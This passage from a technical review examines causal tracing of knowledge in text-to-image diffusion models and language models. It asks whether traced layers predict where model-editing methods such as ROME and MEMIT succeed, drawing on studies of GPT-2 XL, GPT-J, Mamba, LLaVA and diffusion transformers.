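Basu, Zhao and colleagues were surprised that restoring cross-attention layers generally had little effect, since the caption enters the UNet through them. The effect may have been small because they restored one layer at a time. The UNet has 16 cross-attention layers that all read the same noised caption, so restoring one leaves 15 that still bring in corrupted information. Restoring several together, as Meng and colleagues did with MLP outputs, might show a larger effect.

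### A restored layer can carry the unfinished picture

The result for style shows why a strong effect in the UNet is hard to interpret. The first self-attention layer runs before the first cross-attention layer, where the caption enters the network. At the first denoising step, the self-attention layer's output is therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs, which start from the same noise. At later steps, its output depends only on the unfinished image and the step number.

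If restoring the first self-attention layer brings back Van Gogh's style, it must do so by copying in information about the clean run's unfinished picture. That picture already has Van Gogh's brushwork because the rest of the network put it there in earlier steps. The layer may only pass this information on, so its effect is not evidence that it stores anything about Van Gogh.

The same problem can affect any UNet layer, since late in the process the clean activations encode an almost finished picture. Another test in the 2023 paper is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers restored a ResNet layer in the second down-block and replaced the entire caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer, the right objects still appeared. They take this to mean that the layer's activations act as signatures of visual attributes and can bypass the caption, but activations that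 encode the clean picture would have the same effect.

*ActErase* (2026), which presents a method for removing concepts from image models, gives another reason for caution about whole-layer restoration. The paper notes that patching entire feature maps often disrupts unrelated parts of the picture, and its method patches only the regions where the concept appears. A layer's full output evidently contains much more than the concept under study.

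In the UNet, "distributed" means that several layers can each restore the content alone, not that each holds a different part of it. If the same unfinished picture passes through many layers, restoring any one of them could recover the content, as with neighbouring residual states in GPT-2 XL.

Restoring a layer's clean activations only at the first denoising step would separate the caption's influence from that of the unfinished image, because the clean and corrupted runs still have identical images at that point. An experimenter could also copy the activations from a clean run with different starting noise. If the layer carried only style, the corrupted image would take on the clean run's style but keep its own layout.

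### A single state in the text encoder

For all four attributes, the only causal state in the text encoder was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token, which is the end of "Van Gogh" in a caption about style. The early site in GPT-2 XL is also at the last subject token, and both GPT-2 XL and CLIP's text encoder process text from left to right. But the effect in CLIP comes from attention in the first layer, rather than from MLP modules in the middle layers as in GPT-2 XL.

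The early position may reflect how the UNet uses the caption. It can draw on the vectors of all the caption's tokens, not just the last one. Noise on "Van Gogh" also spreads to every token after the name. A clean state restored in the encoder's first layer can still influence those tokens through the 11 later attention layers, but one restored near the end of the encoder has little or no effect on them.

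Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, show how much information those later tokens hold. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions naming two animals, such as "a cat and a dog", and masked the vectors of all the caption's words before they reached the UNet. This left only the start token, the end token and the padding tokens that fill the unused space. Across 400 captions, the share of pictures with neither animal rose only from 1.5% to 4%. The end and padding tokens had evidently picked up information about the animals from the words before them.

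The single causal state may therefore be where the clean name's information is easiest to restore, rather than where the encoder stores knowledge about Van Gogh. This doesn't explain why the MLP layer in the same block had no comparable effect. One could test the explanation by restoring later layers at the last subject token and all the tokens after it. If the style then returned, those layers would still contain the information, but spread over more tokens than the original trace restored.

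### Stable Diffusion 2.1, SD-XL and DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced newer models with different text encoders.

| Model | Text encoder | Trace of the UNet | Trace of the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | CLIP | Many causal layers | One state, in the first self-attention layer |
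| Stable Diffusion v2-1 | A larger CLIP model | Many causal layers | One state, in the same place |
| SD-XL | Two CLIP-type encoders | About 5% of layers causal | No single state |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No significant state | No single state |

They also describe knowledge in SD-XL's UNet as distributed, although only one layer in 20 passes the cut-off. These few causal layers don't form a single site.

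The researchers infer that a single causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder alone. Their results fit this, but the design of the experiment may partly explain why they found no such state in SD-XL. SD-XL has two encoders that both process the caption and pass information to the UNet. Restoring a layer in one encoder would leave the other's vectors corrupted, so it might fail even if each encoder had its own causal state. Restoring the same layer in both encoders at once would be a fairer test.

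In T5, unlike in CLIP, tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Noise on the subject can therefore affect the words before it, and every subject token can attend to the whole name, not only the last. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues point out that tokens after the subject also hold essential information in T5. Two-way attention may not fully explain this, though, because diffusion language models also have it and still show an effect at the last subject token.

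DeepFloyd's UNet also has an unfinished picture in its clean run, so it is harder to explain why copying that picture does not work there. Either its individual layers carry too little of the picture, or other routes through the network override what they carry.

### Changing the caption in a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues considered tracing insufficient because it gave no usable location in some models and too many in others. Their replacement, LocoGen, starts from a clean run and changes the text input to a few cross-attention layers. For example, the model generates an image from the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", but two adjacent layers receive a caption that mentions only a painting. If Van Gogh's style disappears from the image, those layers control it.

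LocoGen changes each group of adjacent cross-attention layers of a given size in turn. For styles and objects, it selects the group whose change most lowers the picture's CLIP-Score with the original caption. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it selects the group whose change most raises the score with a caption naming the new answer.

| Model | Layers changed together | Style | Objects | Facts |
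|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 2 of 16 | From layer 8 | From layer 6 | From layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2-1 | 3 of 16 | From layer 8 | From layer 8 | From layer 7 |
| SD-XL | 3 to 5 of 70 | From layer 45 | From layer 15 | From layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 3 | Layer 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Varies with the prompt | Layer 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

These results are compatible with the traces because LocoGen tests which caption inputs are needed, while tracing tests which layer outputs are enough. The words "Van Gogh" could influence the picture mainly through two cross-attention layers, and many other layers could then carry the style.

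The researchers call what they measure a direct effect, but it is closer to one of Pearl's path-specific effects, because the changed input still affects the image through all the later layers and denoising steps.

They also tested OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model with the same architecture as Stable Diffusion v1-5, and found the same locations in both. They conclude that architecture matters more than training data. But fine-tuning may leave a model's organisation largely intact, so a model trained from scratch on other data would be a better test.

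Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made before and after the change by four models, excluding DeepFloyd. The reported success rate of 92.58% includes every rating above 1 on a five-point scale where 1 means no change. For style, only 37.5% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 86.67% for facts. Changing the chosen layers therefore does affect the pictures, but it often leaves much of an artist's style in place.

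### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image models denoise with a transformer instead of a UNet. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes how, in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, text and image tokens attend to one another in shared attention layers. The caption's vectors change from block to block, so the denoising network continues encoding the caption after the text encoder has finished. This makes it harder to tell whether the text encoder or the denoising network holds the knowledge.

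Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for knowledge in three such models without adding noise to the caption. For each block, they measured how much attention carries from a caption token *j* to an image token *i*:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\|\sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o}\right\|$$

Here *attn* is the attention weight in head *h*, *v* is the content the head reads from the caption token, and *W* writes that content into the image token's state. The researchers ranked the blocks by this measure for words such as "Batman". They then gave the top blocks a neutral caption about "a character" and checked whether Batman disappeared from the image.

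The results varied with both model and content. Knowledge was concentrated in a few of SANA's 10 blocks but spread more widely across PixArt-α's 28. In FLUX, changing 2 of 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals depended on more blocks. Four blocks of PixArt-α were enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, though Van Gogh's took about 12.

The ranking is a useful guide but doesn't always give the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search over groups of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered their style score by 0.081, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070.

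A later finding suggests why the ranking may miss some blocks. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), image tokens in the models it studied attend mostly to template tokens, which are not part of the user's prompt. The first block adds the caption's meaning to the image tokens, and the template tokens take it up from them in the second block. Deeper blocks rely mainly on those template tokens. Measuring attention to the word "Batman" would miss any information about Batman that reaches the image through template tokens.

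Other studies also find that the first blocks are especially important. *TexTailor* (2026) removed blocks one at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Image quality suffered most without one of the first six blocks, a late block, or the 18th block in FLUX. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that later blocks couldn't compensate for the loss of the first block's text processing. But removing a block can disrupt everything after it, so these tests show which blocks the model needs in general, not where it stores knowledge about a particular subject such as Batman.

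Knowledge is therefore distributed in some diffusion transformers, for some kinds of content. Comparing diffusion transformers directly with UNets would require adding noise to a caption and restoring clean activations block by block, which neither Zarei and colleagues nor *TexTailor* did.

### What the image score can miss

CLIP-Score compares the whole picture with the whole caption, so it can rise even if the noised object is still missing. For example, if an experimenter noised "apple" in the caption "A photo of an apple in a kitchen", the score could rise without an apple appearing in the picture.

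| Run | Picture | CLIP-Score | Apple present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | An apple in a kitchen | 0.30 | Yes |
| Corrupted | A blurred kitchen | 0.22 | No |
| Layer A restored | An apple on a grey background | 0.25 | Yes |
| Layer B restored | A sharp kitchen with a bowl of pears | 0.27 | No |

Layer B has the higher score, although only layer A brought back the apple. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using an object detector to look for each named object separately. The detector also makes mistakes, agreeing with people's labels for 81% of 400 pictures, but it measures whether the object is present, which is what matters for an object trace.

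Real differences in CLIP-Score can be small. In PixArt-α, the best group of six blocks for removing style lowered the score only from 0.226 to 0.202. With scores this close, a slightly different cut-off could change which layers count as causal. Zarei and colleagues consider CLIP less reliable for style, so they use a measure designed to compare artistic styles. For other content, they also use LLaVA to check whether it appears in the picture.

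CLIP-Score also can't distinguish a new picture of an apple from a copy of the clean run's picture. Comparing the restored picture with the clean one, region by region, would help show whether a UNet layer restores a concept or a particular image.

### Is this knowledge in the same sense as a text fact?

Restoring a layer in Stable Diffusion can succeed by passing on an instruction from the prompt, without retrieving any further information. For example, the prompt "a blue car" already names everything the picture should show. The model still needs stored information about what a car looks like, but noise on "blue" mainly removes the instruction to use that colour. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, has to supply "Seattle" to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the word isn't in the prompt.

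Artistic styles are closer to stored facts because the name "Van Gogh" doesn't describe his brushwork. Captions such as "the British monarch" come closest, because the model has to work out whom to draw. The 2023 traces covered objects, styles, colours and actions, but no facts of this kind.

LocoGen tested facts such as who the British monarch is, but its replacement caption contained the answer, "Prince Charles". The test could therefore show which layers use a name to draw a face, but not where the model links "British monarch" to a particular person. To trace that link, an experimenter could add noise to the embedding of "British", restore text-encoder states one at a time, and have people identify the monarch in each picture. Restoring UNet layers only at the first denoising step would extend the test to the denoising network without copying in a partly formed image of the monarch.

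## Does the traced layer predict where a fact can be edited?

Causal tracing overwrites activations, so it can't show that a module's weights contain a fact. Editing the weights is a more direct test. If a middle-layer MLP module stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing its weights should make the model place the tower in another city. The model should still give the new city when the question is reworded, and its answers about other landmarks should not change. Meng and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL and took the results as support for their hypothesis. Hase and colleagues later compared traces and edits fact by fact and found almost no relation between them.

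### Writing one fact into one module

Meng and colleagues call their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP module, *W*, as a memory that returns a stored vector (the value) when it receives a particular input (the key). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter records the key at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. Gradient descent then finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the module's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". A single update makes the matrix return the new value for this key:

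$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Here *k* is the key, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the matrix's current output. *C* describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text, which helps limit the edit's effect on other inputs.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME changed facts more cleanly than fine-tuning did. For the edited subject, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the new answer above the old one. For similar subjects, it is the percentage in which the model ranks the old answer first.

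| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

These scores show that ROME edits facts well, but they don't test whether the traced location is the best place to edit. To test that, Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where scores for both paraphrases and similar subjects peaked in the middle layers. Paraphrase scores were highest at the 18th layer, within one layer of the MLP peak in the traces. At earlier or later tokens, edits failed to generalise, affected other subjects, or both.

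This agreement is between averages, and averages can agree even if the trace of a fact reveals nothing about where to edit that fact. Two invented facts show how:

| Invented example | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced effect, fact A | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Traced effect, fact B | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Average traced effect | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Edit success, either fact | 70 | 90 | 70 |

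Both averages peak at layer 10, but fact A is no easier to edit at layer 5, where its tracing effect is strongest, than at layer 15, where tracing finds no effect.

### Comparing traces and edits for 652 facts

Hase and colleagues tested individual facts in GPT-J. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts for which the right answer appeared within the first 36 tokens the model generated. They used the 0.094 noise and five-layer windows discussed earlier. For each fact and layer, they restored MLP outputs at each token in turn and recorded the largest effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise.

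They then used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers from the first to the 28th and last, one layer at a time. Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 90% scores 0.90.

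If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong traced effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J when counting from 1, the correlation between traced effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Because ROME edits at the last subject token, the researchers repeated the comparison using the traced effect at that token alone. They found no positive correlation at any layer.

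They next used regression to predict the rewrite score from the traced effect, the edited layer, or both:

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Traced effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer is known, the trace adds a tenth of a percentage point.

### Almost every edit succeeded

The 94.7% share of variance attributed to the edited layer may mean little more than that edits fail in the last layer. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. We can calculate from the regression's published error that if edits averaged 98% in eight of the nine layers and almost 0% in the last, this difference alone would account for about 94% of the variance.

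The scores were so close to the maximum that there was also little left for the trace to predict. The edited layer explains all but 5.3% of the variance, and the trace accounts for about a fiftieth of that 5.3%. This is still very little, but it's a fairer measure than 0.1% of the total variance.

Paraphrase scores offer a better test because they vary much more within each layer. The edited layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. For prompts about similar subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%. The ceiling on rewrite scores therefore doesn't account for the negative result.

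When Hase and colleagues averaged all three scores, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit at most layers. The model's confidence could be one reason, since facts it predicts with high confidence tend to have stronger normalised traces and may also be harder to overwrite.

The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of factual questions (zsRE), and when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where including the trace raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

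The regression compares different facts at each layer, so its results could be skewed if some facts are easier to edit at every layer. Comparing edits to the same fact at its most strongly traced layer and at other layers would avoid this problem.

The best layer to edit also depends on the measure of success. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. By this measure, later layers were generally better than early ones, nearly the reverse of the trend for their other scores.

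### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Writing in a false answer differs from tracing, which restores a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four further tasks. They tested each with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from adding the trace, in percentage points |
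|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while the subject is noised | 3.2 |

The gains are increases in the explained variance of the rewrite score. The failure on erasure is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most in removing it. Editing five layers, to match the five restored in tracing, made no difference either.

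Tracing results were clearly related to edit success only when fact forcing was done with fine-tuning. There, the trace added 2.7 points when one layer was fine-tuned and 3.2 when five were, compared with 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. Fact amplification has the same aim as fact forcing but doesn't add noise to the input, and it showed no clear relation, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noised input.

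This relation may have little to do with where a fact is stored. Noise damages some prompts more than others, and if the model can easily recover on a prompt, both restoring a state and editing should work well there. Even in this case, the researchers advise ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer.

### Edits in Mamba, LLaVA and diffusion models

In Mamba-2.8b, Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to 2,000 CounterFact records, with each edit changing one of three weight matrices in a block. Editing any of the three worked well over a range of early to middle layers. Edits to the gate's matrix and the output projection generalised less well after about layer 43. This is close to layer 46, where restoring states at the last subject token stops having an effect, so the trace roughly indicated where the usable range ends.

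Tracing was less reliable for choosing which component to edit. In the traces, the gate most closely matched a transformer's MLP module, but edits to the gate suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. Editing the output projection gave the best results overall.

In LLaVA, Basu and colleagues edited a single early MLP layer to correct the model's answers to about 450 questions. The right answer's average probability rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 on paraphrased questions, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones, which matches the traces. The experiment shows that editing an early layer can make LLaVA answer correctly, but it is weak evidence that the layer already stored the right answers, because LLaVA got these questions wrong before the edits.

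*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* moves a four-layer editing window through each model and correlates editing success with the traced effect across layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where the traced effect faded after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working far past them. Analyses using gradients and disabled MLP modules matched Dream's trace, so an inaccurate trace is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

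The best token to edit can also differ from the one where the trace peaks. In DiffuGPT-m, the trace peaked at the first subject token, but edits succeeded in 91% of cases at the last subject token and 62% at the first. The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing them instead of relying on the traces.

### Do traced layers make better targets in newer work?

Some editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) adds up the traced effects over adjacent layers and uses MEMIT to edit the range with the highest total. The effect peaks at layer 14 in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B and at layer 11 in OLMo2-7B, where it is much weaker. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits different layers for different forms of a rule. Formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in about layers 2 to 4, and worked instances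 in layers 13 to 15. Swapping the two groups of layers would test whether this assignment matters.

The most direct recent comparison concerns Gemma 3 and an editor that uses trained networks to compute the weight changes. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing the layers:

| Choice of layers | Reliability | Generality | Locality | FG-Gen. |
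|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three layers | 94.77 | 93.09 | 96.43 | 70.90 |
| Traced layers | 95.22 | 93.33 | 96.78 | 75.01 |
| Layers chosen for each input | 96.00 | 91.09 | 95.90 | 76.25 |

Traced layers beat the last three layers by less than half a point on the first three scores and by about four points on FG-Gen., an additional measure of generalisation. They did worse on the additional locality score (17.43 against 19.83). The last three layers are also a weak baseline. A comparison with randomly chosen middle layers would show whether tracing helps beyond avoiding the final layers.

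Traced layers can also shift with the wording of a prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the answer "Paris" traced to layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 20 after "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and to layer 12 after a third wording. In a left-to-right model, the clean states at "The Eiffel Tower" are identical in the first two prompts, so the shift between them must come from how the model uses that information at later words, or from chance in the noise, rather than from what it retrieves at the name. A few prompts don't establish how often this happens, but here tracing gives three different layers to someone who wants a single edit to hold in every wording.

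*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit instead of whole layers. It reports that editors based on causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts. This could be because the wrong layers were chosen, or because the editors change a whole matrix when changing a few neurons would be enough.

### Why can an edit succeed away from the traced layer?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. This is plausible because ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer while the rest of the model runs as usual. If other layers still supply "Seattle", gradient descent can find a vector strong enough to outweigh them.

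If the trace is right, a successful edit above the traced layers must override what those layers supply. Suppose that MLP modules up to layer 10 supply "Seattle" and the experimenter edits layer 20. The lower modules keep their weights and receive the same inputs, so they still supply "Seattle". An edit below the traced layers can instead change the input from which later modules would have retrieved the city.

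Another reading is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies states that carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing shows where a new vector can change it. This reading is compatible with overriding, and the near-zero correlations support the two together over the assumption that the best place to edit is where the model stores the fact. If ROME succeeds almost anywhere in GPT-J, its success at the traced layer is a weak check on tracing, because it is poor evidence that the fact was there. Since the two methods may measure different things, the lack of correlation doesn't show that the traces are wrong either.

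Average traces may still help to choose a token and a broad range of layers to edit. The evidence for the token is fairly good. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token, and edits work best there in GPT-2 XL and in the diffusion models, although the trace in DiffuGPT-m points to a different token. For layers, the average tracing and editing results agree well in GPT-2 XL and LLaDA but poorly in Dream, so a trace can suggest which layers to try first, but the edits still need to be tested.

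One problem with the idea that many layers could hold the same fact is that later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters. Hase and colleagues cite a BERT study as evidence that arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a model. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study to suggest that layers are interchangeable. Both could be right if neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable and distant ones aren't. That would also fit edits that work across a broad range of layers and fail at the end of the model.
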